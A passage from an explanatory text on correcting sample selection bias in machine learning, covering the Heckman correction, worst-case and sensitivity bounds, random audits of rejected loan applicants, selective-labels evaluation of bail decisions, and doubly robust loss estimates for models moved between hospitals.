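An interval centred 0.58 too high must extend about 1.1 in each direction to cover 85% of outcomes, while a correctly centred one must extend only about 0.8 to cover 90%. Nearly all the outcomes that the off-centre interval misses are below its lower end. A bank that used such a model would expect too much profit from the applicants it usually rejects, even though the coverage looked acceptable. The coverage also depends on how far apart the networks end up, so another training schedule could produce different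 coverage from the same data.

With an instrument, the joint fit covered 89.1% and estimated the correlation as 0.90 on average, but only after Howe held the correlation at zero for the first 100 of 1,500 passes through the data. If the correlation could vary from the start, the flexible outcome network learned the biased curve and left nothing for the correction to explain. In one such trial, the estimated correlation fell to 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Howe recommends the two-step method as the default because it doesn't need such tuning.

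The normal model is exactly right in these simulations because Howe generated the errors from it. A more demanding test used real data on California house prices and on wine quality, with a selection rule that Howe imposed, including an artificial instrument. In the regions selected against, the two-step correction had a calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual frequencies, of 0.051 for houses and 0.138 for wine. The deep ensemble's errors were 0.201 and 0.223. An ensemble trained on all the data before selection still had errors of 0.026 and 0.049. Some other methods matched the correction's coverage, but they did so by widening their intervals everywhere. One covered 98% of outcomes in the well-sampled housing regions, where it should have covered 90%.

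Howe also fitted the model to real tables of benchmark results, where researchers choose which scores to publish. The tables offered no instrument, and 8 of 13 fits returned a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, a common sign that the data cannot determine it.

Ensembles can agree on a wrong answer for other reasons too. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of uncertainty estimates, shows an ensemble whose members disagreed little in a region where restrictions on the model made their predictions systematically wrong. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), networks trained from different starting points learned nearly the same function and still agreed when the inputs shifted and the networks' errors grew. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right, although disagreement can be a useful warning.

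### Long-standing criticisms

Economists criticised the Heckman correction long before anyone applied it to neural networks, partly because its assumption of a normal distribution is only a convenience. Toomet and Henningsen tested a related model, in which each case has one of two possible outcomes, on 1,000 cases with strongly skewed errors. Even with an instrument, the model estimated one intercept as −0.71, with a standard error of 0.04, when the true value was zero. In many other runs, the fitting procedure failed to reach an answer.

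Another objection is that good instruments are rare, because most things that affect selection also affect the outcome. Bushway and colleagues reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* that used the correction and found only four with a potentially valid instrument. In two of the others, the inverse Mills ratio correlated at 0.9 or higher with crime severity, and the researchers could fit their model of sentence length only by leaving severity out. The review also found many calculation errors. Only three articles clearly used the inverse Mills ratio, while many others substituted the predicted selection probability.

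*On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) notes that theory often does not indicate which variables belong only in the selection equation, and considers searching through the possible combinations of variables. A search cannot replace knowledge of how the data arose because different causes can produce the same data. In the bank's example, the difference between the two officers' averages would look the same whether selection or different interest rates caused it.

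Without a good instrument, correcting for selection can make estimates worse. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, recommends checking for collinearity before choosing a method. He prefers the joint fit when collinearity is low. When it is high, he finds ordinary regression on the selected cases to be the most robust of the simple methods. That regression is biased, but the corrected estimate may vary so much from sample to sample that it is usually further from the truth.

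Bushway and colleagues point out that comparing the corrected and uncorrected results is informative only if the correction is valid. As with weights, agreement alone therefore does not show that selection is harmless.

The correction also can't be applied directly to classifiers, because the bias term above is for a numerical outcome with additive noise. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) notes that non-linear models need other terms. For yes-or-no outcomes, Bushway and colleagues point to the bivariate probit, which models selection and the outcome as related yes-or-no events.

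### Flexible models of the errors

One response to the first criticism is to let the data determine the shape of the errors. O'Neill (2025), in *Type 2 Tobit Sample Selection Models with Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*, replaces both straight-line equations with sums of decision trees and represents the errors as a mixture of normal distributions. The mixture can be skewed or have several peaks, and the model returns a range of plausible values for the strength of hidden selection. But a good instrument matters more in a more flexible model, which has no fixed curve or noise shape from which to infer the selection.

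Bia, Huber and Lafférs (2020), in *Double machine learning for sample selection models*, estimate the selection probability from the inputs and the instrument, then compare selected cases with the same inputs and selection probability, instead of using the inverse Mills ratio. The unrecorded cause u had to exceed the same cut-off in each of these cases, so its distribution is the same among them, whether or not that distribution is normal.

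Double machine learning can estimate the effect of a treatment, such as job training, on an outcome, such as wages. It fits flexible models of selection, treatment and outcome on one part of the data and estimates the effect on another. It combines the models so that small errors in any of them have very little influence on the result. Bia and colleagues applied it to Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, and found some evidence that training raised women's hourly wages in the longer run.

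A treatment effect is easier to recover than a prediction because it is a difference between two averages. If selection raises both averages equally, the bias cancels. The bank needs the level of profit, and without assuming a normal curve it can learn this directly only from officers who approve nearly everyone. If the most lenient officer approves 80% of applicants, the bank has to assume how average profit would change between 80% and 100%.

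Many datasets also have more than one hidden selection step, as when the hospital first had to record a patient and then order an X-ray. Dolgikh and Potanin extend double machine learning to such cases by estimating a separate probability for each step. For example, the share of income a household spends on food is known only if the household reports both its income and its food spending, and different unrecorded causes may affect whether it reports each one. Their simulations show that combining the steps into one equation can make the estimates less accurate.

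### Decision-makers as instruments

For yes-or-no outcomes, differences between decision-makers can replace the normal model. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023; ICML 2025), Chen, Li and Mao study selective labels, which are outcomes that exist only for cases an earlier decision let through. They use the identity of the loan officer or judge as the instrument. This requires that officers differ in how readily they approve similar applicants, that their assignment is unrelated to hidden causes once the recorded inputs are known, and that they affect the recorded outcome only through the decision.

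Suppose two officers each receive 100 similar applicants. The lenient officer approves 80, of whom 64 repay, and the strict one approves 40, of whom 36 repay. With two officers, the formula that Chen and colleagues use for the repayment rate among all applicants becomes

(64 − 36) / (80 − 40) = 70%

If the strict officer approves only applicants the lenient officer would also approve, this is the repayment rate of applicants only the lenient officer approves. It equals the rate for all applicants only if 30% of the 20 applicants neither officer approves would repay. An instrument that meets all three conditions is therefore not enough to determine the rate for all applicants.

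Chen and colleagues' extra condition is that the hidden causes that change how much the choice of officer affects approval must be uncorrelated with the hidden causes of repayment. This holds, for example, if every officer's private impression raises or lowers the chance of approval by the same amount. They consider the condition too strong for many applications. Without it, the lenient officer's records still place the repayment rate for all applicants between 64%, if none of the 20 rejected applicants would repay, and 84%, if all of them would. Chen and colleagues train a classifier to minimise its worst possible error over such ranges.

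They tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten officers, assigned one to each loan at random, and hid the outcomes of the loans the officers rejected. Reweighting by the recorded inputs gave about the same accuracy as ignoring selection. The new methods' advantage grew as the hidden variable became more important, especially for the classifier based on ranges. That classifier did better than the exact formula even when the extra condition held, probably because the formula divides by an estimated quantity that can be close to zero.

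This test used simulated officers and a dataset containing only loans that a real lender had already approved. It therefore shows how well the methods undo a known, artificial selection rule, but not how they would perform on the applicants the lender turned away. A developer without an instrument can usually obtain only a range of estimates, for example by assuming a limit on how strong the hidden causes could be. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) does this for the gender wage gap in the United States.

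## Setting bounds and choosing which missing outcomes to collect

A developer who has no instrument and doesn't know the selection rule can still work out how wrong an estimate could be. Most outcomes have a lowest and a highest possible value. Filling in the missing outcomes first with the lowest value and then with the highest gives a range that must contain the true value. If the range is too wide to be useful, the developer can narrow it by making further assumptions or collecting some of the missing outcomes.

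### Worst-case bounds

Suppose 100,000 people apply to a bank for a loan. The bank approves 70,000 of them, and 3,500 of those (5%) default. To find the share of all applicants who would default if they got a loan, let y = 1 stand for default:

P(y=1) = P(y=1 | S=1) P(S=1) + P(y=1 | S=0) P(S=0)

The first term is 0.05 × 0.7, or 3.5%. In the second term, the bank knows that P(S=0) is 0.3 but has no data on the default rate among rejected applicants. The overall default rate is therefore between 3.5%, if none of them would default, and 33.5%, if all of them would.

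Manski introduced this kind of bound for outcomes with known limits in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). The width of the range equals the share of missing outcomes times the gap between the highest and lowest possible outcome. For ratings from one to five stars with 40% missing, the range for the average is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 stars wide. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee a narrower range without further information.

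If the outcome has no limits, as with profit, the average could be anything, but the median is still bounded. With 30% of profits missing, the true median must lie between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the recorded profits.

Adding more applicants would not narrow the bank's range, because 30% of the outcomes would still be missing. The bank could get a single figure by assuming that rejected applicants default as often as approved ones. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that such an assumption may greatly reduce credibility, and recommends starting from the range that needs no assumption.

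The bank can also calculate a range for each type of applicant:

| Applicant's job | Applicants | Approved | Defaults | Possible default rate for all applicants of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 50,000 | 45,000 | 900 (2%) | 1.8% to 11.8% |
| Recent | 25,000 | 17,500 | 1,400 (8%) | 5.6% to 35.6% |
| None | 25,000 | 7,500 | 1,200 (16%) | 4.8% to 74.8% |

The overall range is still 3.5% to 33.5%, but most of the uncertainty comes from applicants without a job, whom the bank usually rejects.

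### Where the correct class is certain

A classifier needs to know only which outcome is more likely, and sometimes the worst-case range is enough to settle that. For cases with inputs x,

P(y=1 | x) = P(y=1 | x, S=1) P(S=1 | x) + P(y=1 | x, S=0) P(S=0 | x)

The last term cannot be negative. If

P(y=1 | x, S=1) · P(S=1 | x) > 1/2

then most cases with inputs x have y = 1, whatever the selection rule was. The same argument works for y = 0. Matthias Hein derived this condition in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues.

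The bank approves 90% of loan applicants with a long-term job, and 98% of those approved repay, so at least 0.9 × 0.98 = 88% of all such applicants would repay. For applicants with a recent job, the minimum is 0.7 × 0.92 = 64%. Both are above half, so "repays" is the right prediction for both types, even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted. For applicants without a job, the minimum is only 25%, so either prediction could be correct.

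The cut-off of one half treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a bank should lend only when the chance of default is below 20%, the product has to exceed 0.8, and only applicants with a long-term job pass.

To estimate P(S=1 | x) for this condition from a separate sample of target inputs, the developer also needs to know the overall selection rate. For example, if people over 60 make up 10% of approved applicants and 8% of all applicants, their approval rate is 1.25 times the overall rate (0.10 / 0.08). Their approval rate is then 87.5% if the bank approves 70% of all applicants, but 50% if it approves 40%.

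Hein cautions that the guaranteed regions may cover only a small part of the target population, because the condition cannot hold where fewer than half of the cases were selected. Hein also notes that importance weighting gives the most weight to these rarely selected cases, as it did with the strict officer's loans.

Wide bounds can also be enough to choose between models. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study decision rules that affect two groups of people, without making assumptions about how outcomes went missing. They give a test of whether the current decision rule could be an efficient trade-off between accuracy and fairness, given the data. If the data exclude this possibility, the method constructs another rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.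 The result is theoretical, and they are still working on applications to real data.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The bank might assume that its officers are no worse than chance at spotting risky applicants. Rejected applicants of each type would then default at least as often as approved ones of the same type. This is a monotonicity assumption, because it fixes the direction of a relationship but not its size. It raises the lower bound from 3.5% to 7%, the default rate if rejected and approved applicants of the same type are equally risky. It does not change the upper bound.

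An upper bound requires a limit on how much the hidden causes matter. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, uses a number Γ (gamma) to limit the difference in odds between hidden and recorded outcomes. If Γ = 2, the odds of default for rejected applicants are at most twice, and at least half, the odds for approved applicants with the same inputs. By Bayes' rule, this also means that the odds of approval differ by at most a factor of two between applicants who would repay and otherwise similar applicants who would default. If p is the default rate among approved applicants, the rate among rejected ones lies between

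p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

For applicants without a job, p is 16%, so Γ = 2 allows rates from 8.7% to 27.6%. Combining the three types gives these ranges for the bank's overall default rate:

| Assumption | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 33.5% |
| Rejected applicants are at least as risky as approved ones of the same type | 7.0% | 33.5% |
| Γ = 3 | 4.8% | 11.7% |
| Γ = 2 | 5.4% | 9.6% |
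| Γ = 2, and rejected applicants are at least as risky | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Γ = 1 (missing at random) | 7.0% | 7.0% |

The recorded outcomes cannot determine Γ, but an expert may be able to suggest a value. If 10% of approved applicants default and a loan officer is confident that between 5% and 20% of similar rejected applicants would have defaulted, the smallest Γ that allows this range is 2.25. An expert can also bound the default rate among rejected applicants directly, much as Wald bounded how quickly a plane's chance of survival could fall from one hit to the next. If no more than 30% of rejected applicants would have defaulted, the overall default rate is at most 12.5%.

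The formula requires one value of Γ that holds for every type of applicant, and some approved applicants of each type. It also fails if no approved applicants of a type defaulted, because with p = 0 it gives a default rate of zero for rejected applicants of that type too, however large Γ is.

The bank can also ask how large Γ would have to be to change its decision. If it can tolerate a default rate of 12%, its decision stays the same for any Γ up to a little over 3. The bank then has to judge whether officers' private impressions could plausibly triple the odds of approval.

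Hein shows how a similar cap limits the harm that selection can do to a classifier. Suppose cases of one class are at most 1.5 times as likely to be selected as otherwise identical cases of the other class. Then wherever a class makes up at least 60% of the selected cases, it is also the more common class in the population. If 10% of the target population falls where neither class reaches 60% of the selected cases, the best classifier for the selected data has an error rate at most two percentage points above that of the best possible classifier.

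### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Bjelac and colleagues express a hidden cause's strength as the share of variation it explains. They estimate the difference in average outcome between two groups when some outcomes are missing, and show that

|bias| ≤ scale × C_Y × C_S

The scale comes from the recorded data. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the hidden cause would explain. C_S measures how much the selection weights would change if they also depended on the hidden cause. If either is zero, there is no bias.

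They applied this to the gender wage gap in the 2016 American Community Survey, where some employed people did not report their wages. The data covered 297,178 people with a college degree and 372,728 with a high school degree. Allowing for selection on the recorded variables raised the estimated gap for the college group from 0.099 to 0.128 on a logarithmic scale. The higher figure means women earned about 12% less than comparable men. For the high school group, the estimate rose from 0.141 to 0.172.

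To reduce the college group's gap to zero, a hidden cause would have to explain at least 6.3% of the remaining variation in both wages and people's tendency to report them. Bjelac and colleagues say that no recorded variable comes close. Leaving out marital status, the most influential group of variables, changed the estimate by only 0.55 percentage points.

This is reasonable evidence that the gap is real, but weaker evidence about its size. Another method that also allows for selection gave 0.153 instead of 0.128, a much larger difference than the one from leaving out marital status. Comparisons with recorded variables can also mislead if people decide whether to report a wage based on the wage itself, because the wage may affect that decision more than any recorded variable does.

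### An upper bound for medical models

Liu and colleagues bound the average loss of a medical model in a wider population than the one its training data came from. They assume that the training data include every variable that affected selection, and that the developer has full population data on some of these variables, such as age and income, but only population averages and variances for the others.

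The method weights the training cases using the variables that have full population data and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose disability affects who goes to a hospital, but the developer doesn't know how common it is at each income level in the population. At one income level, a combination of symptoms and diagnosis makes up 6% of the hospital's disabled patients, 2% of its other patients and 3% of all its patients. Whatever the share of disabled people in the population at that income level, the combination cannot exceed 6%, which is twice its share among all the patients, so the method counts each such case twice. Doing this for every combination gives a total loss at least as high as the true one.

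Liu and colleagues tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, by simulating a selection rule based on variables such as income and insurance. The bound was valid, within a small tolerance, in 97% of tests, compared with 82% for the best alternative. This comparison favours the bound, because the alternatives estimate the loss itself, and an accurate estimate will often fall slightly below the true value. Better evidence for the bound is that it exceeded the true log loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, by only 0.06 on average and by no more than 0.17 in 95% of tests.

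Another test used models trained on real records from one Boston hospital, with All of Us as the wider population. The bound was close to the true loss for high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, where the true loss could be checked. The bound can be too low if the sample is small or selection is very strong, because some kinds of patient may then be absent from the training data. It also does not account for selection on unrecorded causes.

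### A random audit

Collecting some of the missing outcomes can narrow the range far more than most assumptions. Suppose the bank picks 200 of its 30,000 rejected applicants by lottery and lends to them anyway, and 40 of them default. The default rate among rejected applicants is then about 20%, so the overall rate is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%

The standard error for the 200 loans is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. Rejected applicants are 30% of the total, so the 95% margin for the overall rate is 0.3 × 1.96 × 2.8, or about 1.7 points. With only the 70,000 approved loans, the range for the overall rate was 30 points wide. Adding the 200 audited loans narrows it to just over 3 points.

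The audit also reveals the selection rule. If 20% of the 30,000 rejected applicants would default, the bank rejected about 6,000 would-be defaulters and approved 3,500. The bank therefore approved about 37% of would-be defaulters and, by the same calculation, 73% of those who would repay.

Part of this difference could come from recorded inputs such as employment. Suppose the audit results by type are:

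| Applicant's job | Audited | Defaults in the audit | Defaults expected if missing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 33 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Recent | 50 | 7 | 4.0 |
| None | 117 | 32 | 18.7 |

If officers had used only the recorded inputs, the bank would expect about 23 defaults, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Forty is nearly four standard deviations higher, so the officers must have noticed something that isn't in the file. The outcomes of approved loans alone could not have shown this. The results also suggest a Γ of about 2, although this estimate is imprecise for small groups. For example, one default in 33 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 16%.

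The lottery is essential because, as Mansouri points out, if staff choose whom to audit, the results describe only the people they chose. The bank can give applicants different chances of selection if it records those chances and weights the results accordingly. Refusals cause a similar problem. If 50 of the 200 turn down the loan and 30 of the other 150 default, the default rate among rejected applicants could be anywhere from 15% to 40%, and the overall rate from 8% to 15.5%.

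### Costs and ethical limits

If each default costs the bank $5,000 and each repaid loan earns $1,000, the bank loses $200,000 on the 40 loans that default and earns $160,000 on the other 160. The net cost is $40,000, or $200 per outcome. The bank must also wait for the loans to mature, which can take years, and by then its applicants and selection rule may have changed.

Some missing outcomes are much easier to collect because they already exist. For example, if a patient was treated at another hospital, linking the two hospitals' records would reveal what happened. But a rejected applicant has no repayment record for a loan the bank never made. Mansouri notes that methods for recovering existing outcomes do not apply to such cases, which require an experiment or further assumptions about cause and effect.

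Experiments that collect missing outcomes can harm the people in them. An unaffordable loan can leave a borrower with debts and a damaged credit record, so a default hurts the borrower as well as the bank. In a hospital, an extra blood test for randomly chosen patients is usually a small burden, but withholding a treatment that doctors believe a patient needs is much harder to justify, however useful the outcome would be for a model.

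A lottery is easier to defend among borderline cases, where experts disagree about the right decision and the participants consent. But an audit limited to those cases provides no evidence about the others. If the bank excludes its 10,000 riskiest applicants from the lottery, the audit doesn't represent a tenth of all outcomes, and the worst-case range remains at least 10 points wide. For patients whom no doctor would leave untreated, developers may have to accept a wide range or restrict the model's use.

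Collecting data can also burden some groups more than others and expose private financial or medical information. Mansouri recommends checking how the burden is distributed, obtaining consent or other authorisation, and limiting what is collected and how long it is kept.

### Which outcomes to reveal first

Mansouri's main subject is tail risk, the average loss among the cases where a model does worst, such as the worst 5%. Missing outcomes matter especially for tail risk because the model's largest errors may be in the cases whose outcomes are missing.

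For example, suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of default for everyone, so its squared-error loss is 0.64 for a default and 0.04 for a repayment. Half of the outcomes are recorded, and a third of those are defaults. If Γ = 2, the default rate among the unrecorded half is between 20% and 50%, so defaults make up 27% to 42% of all cases. The average loss over the worst half of cases is then between 0.36 and 0.54. Mansouri proves that every value in such a range is possible, so only more outcomes or stronger assumptions can narrow it.

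To decide which outcomes to collect, Mansouri ranks the hidden cases by

(range of possible probabilities × difference in excess loss) / cost

Excess loss is the amount by which the loss exceeds a cut-off that marks the start of the tail. The difference is between the excess loss if the applicant defaults and the excess loss if the applicant repays. With Γ = 3 and a cut-off of 0.5, and if the model's predictions match the default rates among similar approved applicants, four rejected applicants would score as follows:

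| Predicted chance of default | Possible range | Difference in excess loss | Score at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 8% to 43% | 0.14 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 4% to 25% | 0.31 | 0.066 |
| 2% | 1% to 6% | 0.46 | 0.023 |

The first applicant's outcome is the hardest to predict, but revealing it would not change the tail risk because the loss is 0.25 either way. If all outcomes cost the same to collect, the applicant with a 10% prediction comes first. That applicant would come after the one with a 20% prediction if their outcome cost twice as much to collect. Mansouri proves that, for a fixed model and cut-off, collecting outcomes in this order is the cheapest way to reduce the ambiguity to any chosen level.

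Mansouri tested the method on 53,367 loans with known outcomes from the American lender LendingClub. In each of 20 trials, a simulated selection rule hid about 55% of the outcomes. The odds of selection were three times as high for repaid loans as for otherwise similar defaults. Revealing 16% of the hidden outcomes in order of score removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for random choices. Choosing the cases with the most uncertain predictions, a common approach in active learning, removed almost none.

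In the same trials, wrongly assuming that outcomes were missing at random led the method to rank all 120 pairs of models, 16 of them incorrectly. With the correct Γ of 3, it ranked 37 of the 60 pairs for the worst 5% of losses, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. For the worst 10%, it could not rank any of the 60 pairs.

Mansouri also analysed all 390,644 applications from 2012. Among issued loans, a model that gave extra weight to defaults had the lowest tail risk of three models, but across all applicants its estimated tail risk was the highest, even with Γ = 1. The result for all applicants relies heavily on extrapolation, because 180,903 of them had credit scores below the lender's minimum and none of those received a loan.

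A model can have low ambiguity and still be poor. A model that predicts 50% for everyone always has a loss of 0.25, so its tail risk is known exactly and is much lower than the other models'. But its average loss is almost twice theirs, and its predictions don't distinguish between applicants.

The comparison with random choices also understates the value of a random audit. Mansouri's calculation keeps the original limits on every outcome that is still hidden, as if the revealed outcomes carried no information about the others. But 16% of the hidden outcomes is about 4,700 loans, and a random sample of that size would give a good estimate of the default rate among the rest. Mansouri acknowledges that known randomisation can reveal more than this calculation allows. A bank could begin with a random audit to estimate Γ and then use the ranking to choose further cases. It could also combine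 the two by giving every rejected applicant some chance of an audit, with a higher chance for those near the top of the ranking, and weighting the outcomes by the inverse of those chances.

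## Testing a model when only some outcomes were observed

A random audit gives a developer a fair test set, but many developers have to judge a model using only the outcomes that past decisions revealed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Only a released defendant can fail to appear in court, so the records contain no outcome for anyone the judge jailed.

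Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would make better decisions than the judges. If a judge released someone the model would have jailed, the developer can check the records to see whether jailing that person would have prevented a missed court date, but there is no outcome to check for someone the judge jailed and the model would have released. The outcomes of released defendants with similar files may be a poor substitute, because judges, like loan officers, may act on impressions that aren't recorded in the file.

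### Making a lenient judge stricter

The method that Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed, called contraction, avoids guessing the outcomes of jailed defendants. It starts with the most lenient judge's decisions and uses the model to make them stricter:

1. Find the judge with the highest release rate. Suppose this judge heard 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants, of whom 180 failed to appear.
2. Rank those 900 defendants by the model's predicted risk.
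3. Choose a lower release rate, such as 70%. The judge already jailed 100 people, so the model has to jail the 200 riskiest of the 900.
4. Count the missed court dates among the remaining 700. If there are 90, the failure rate is 90 / 1,000, or 9%.

The developer can compare this with a stricter judge who also released 700 of 1,000 defendants. If 112 of them failed to appear, that judge's failure rate is 11.2% of all 1,000 defendants, and the lenient judge and the model together would have had 22 fewer missed court dates.

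As when loan officers serve as instruments, the judges must differ in leniency, the court must assign cases to them at random, and the choice of judge must have no other effect on released defendants. A large advantage over weighting is that the judges' reasons don't have to be in the file. But the method can't test the model at release rates above the most lenient judge's 90%. It can also be imprecise, because it tests the model on only one judge's cases. With 1,000 cases per judge, the 95% interval for the difference of 2.2 percentage points runs from about −0.4 to 4.8.

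A less obvious assumption is that the model would also jail nearly everyone the lenient judge jailed. The 9% figure describes the model alone only if this is true. Contraction keeps all 100 of those people in jail, but the model alone might release some. Suppose it ranked 40 of them among the safest 700 of all 1,000 defendants. It would then release those 40, whose outcomes were never recorded, and 660 people with recorded outcomes, of whom perhaps 82 missed a court date. The total who would miss a court date could be anywhere from 82 to 122, a range that includes the stricter judge's 112.

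Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) also used differences between judges in their study of New York City arrests, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people. But they warned that judges may care about things the model does not predict, such as violent crime or racial inequity, so a lower failure rate does not by itself make the decisions better. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues that improve on such heuristics and estimate the key measures more efficiently.

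### A new hospital as well as missing outcomes

Contraction requires several decision-makers with comparable cases. A hospital may not have them, and its developers often face a further problem, because they want to know how a model will perform at another hospital with different patients. Ulichney and Coston address both problems together. Their method uses selectively tested patients from one hospital, the source, and the inputs but no outcomes of patients at another, the target. It rests on four assumptions:

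| Assumption | Meaning | Can the data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on recorded variables | At the source hospital, whether a patient has a test is unrelated to the outcome once the inputs are known | Not directly |
| Covariate shift | Patients with the same inputs have the same chance of each outcome at both hospitals | Not directly |
| Positivity | Every kind of patient has at least some minimum chance of a test at the source hospital | Partly |
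| Bounded ratio | No kind of patient is more than a fixed number of times as common at the target hospital as at the source | Partly, by comparing inputs |

A random audit at the source hospital could test the first assumption, and a few outcomes from the target hospital could test the second. A developer who has only the existing records cannot run either test.

As before, S = 1 marks a recorded outcome and e(x) is the selection probability, here at the source hospital. Let w(x) be how many times as common patients with inputs x are at the target hospital as at the source. Under the four assumptions, the model's average loss at the target hospital is

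target loss = E_source[w(x) × S / e(x) × loss]

The factor w(x) adjusts for the different patients, and S / e(x) adjusts for the missing tests. Suppose the source hospital has 800 younger patients and 200 older ones, and the target hospital has 40% younger and 60% older patients. The model makes more errors on older patients, whom the source hospital seldom tests:

| Source patients | Number | Tested | Errors | w(x) | 1 / e(x) | Combined weight |
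|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 800 | 400 | 40 (10%) | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Older | 200 | 40 | 12 (30%) | 3 | 5 | 15 |

The raw error rate among tested patients is 52 / 440, or 11.8%. Adjusting only for the missing tests raises it to 14%, and adjusting only for the different mix of patients raises it to 17.5%. With both adjustments, the weighted number of errors is 40 × 1 + 12 × 15 = 220 out of a weighted total of 1,000, or 22%. This matches the true rate, 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%. However, the estimate now depends mostly on 40 older patients, and the effective sample size falls from 440 to about 106.

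### Why the estimate tolerates some errors

In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and errors in them carry straight over to the result. An alternative is to fit a model m(x) of the loss on tested patients and average its predictions over the target hospital's patients, but then any error in m(x) carries over instead. Ulichney and Coston combine the two:

estimate = average of m(x) over target patients + average of w(x) × S / e(x) × (loss − m(x)) over source patients

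The second average uses the tested patients to correct the loss model's mistakes. Suppose the loss model wrongly predicts an error rate of 10% for everyone, so the first average is 10%. The 40 older tested patients each have a weight of 15, and their losses are on average 0.2 higher than predicted, so they add 40 × 15 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 12 percentage points. The total is again 22%.

Suppose instead that the loss model is right, but the developer thinks the hospital tests 40% of older patients when it actually tests 20%, and so gives them half the correct weight. The first average is already 22%. The differences between actual and predicted losses average zero within each age group, so their weighted average is also zero, even with the wrong weight. An estimator with this property is called doubly robust, because it is accurate in large samples if either the loss model or the weights are right.

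If both the loss model and the weights are wrong, the estimate is wrong, and in the example it would be 10 + 6 = 16%. But the error depends on the product of the two mistakes, which is very small when both are small. Suppose the loss model predicts 28% for older patients instead of 30%, and the weight given to those patients is 10% too low. The loss model alone would give an error of 1.2 percentage points and the weights alone an error of 1.8 points, but the combined estimate is off by only 0.12 points.

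This matters for flexible machine learning models, whose errors often shrink slowly as the sample grows. If the errors in the loss model and the weights each shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases, their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the usual rate for sampling error. The developer can then calculate ordinary confidence intervals. As in other double machine learning methods, Ulichney and Coston fit the component models on different patients from those they use for the estimate.

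Double robustness doesn't help if the source hospital tests older patients mainly when they look ill in ways the file doesn't record, because the loss model and the weighted corrections would then both be based on the same unrepresentative patients.

### The hospital experiments

Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 admissions to intensive care units in the United States. They chose a source hospital with fairly typical patients and three target hospitals with a different mix of ages or ethnic groups. They kept the patients' 26 real inputs but simulated the outcomes and the testing so that they would know the right answers. Older patients had a higher risk, and with stronger selection the simulated hospital was less likely to record their outcomes. The overall share of patients with recorded outcomes stayed near 30%, or about 220 of the 730 source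 patients in the evaluation.

The doubly robust estimate had the least bias at all three target hospitals. Adjusting only for the difference in patients overestimated the loss at every hospital, and the error grew as selection got stronger. Adjusting only for missing outcomes gave estimates that were about right when the source and target were the same hospital, but biased at the other three. Multiplying the two weights without a loss model also gave clearly biased estimates.

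The doubly robust method's advantage was less clear in typical error, which combines bias and noise. Adjusting only for differences in the patient population did about as well at the hospital with younger patients, and adjusting only for missing outcomes did about as well at the hospital with more white patients. At the hospital with older patients, the intervals were too wide to rank the methods. Each setting had only 20 simulated runs, so the results are good evidence about bias but weaker evidence that the method is usually more accurate.

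Ulichney and Coston also used real test results, including BNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart. For BNP, both the uncorrected loss and the estimate that adjusted only for missing outcomes were significantly below the doubly robust estimate at two of the three target hospitals. Nobody knows the results of tests that doctors did not order, so these differences can't show which estimate was right.

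Separate simulations broke one assumption at a time:

| Violation | Effect on the doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|
| A hidden variable affects both testing and outcomes | Bias grows with the violation, though the method is among the best for mild to moderate cases |
| Outcomes for the same inputs differ between source and target | Bias grows, about as much as with the two weights alone |
| No outcomes at all in one extreme region of the source data | Still unbiased |
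| More target cases in a region that is rare in the source data | Least biased of the methods |

The result for missing regions is probably too encouraging, because the region without outcomes likely contained few target cases. Removing outcomes where target cases are common would be a harder test.

If no outcomes were observed for a whole kind of patient, the developer can instead restrict the model's use. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, train one network to recognise patients like those in the study and another to make the medical prediction, which they use only for the recognised patients. In their simulations, performance differed substantially between patients who resembled the study's participants and those who resembled the people it left out, so the restriction might be worthwhile. Decisions about the remaining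 patients still have to be made another way.

### When graders choose what to grade

Prediction-powered inference has a similar form, but its original version makes a much stronger assumption about selection. It combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable outcomes. Evaluators of language models, for example, can use it to combine automatic grades with a small number of human ones. For an average, a common form is

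estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (outcome − prediction) over graded cases

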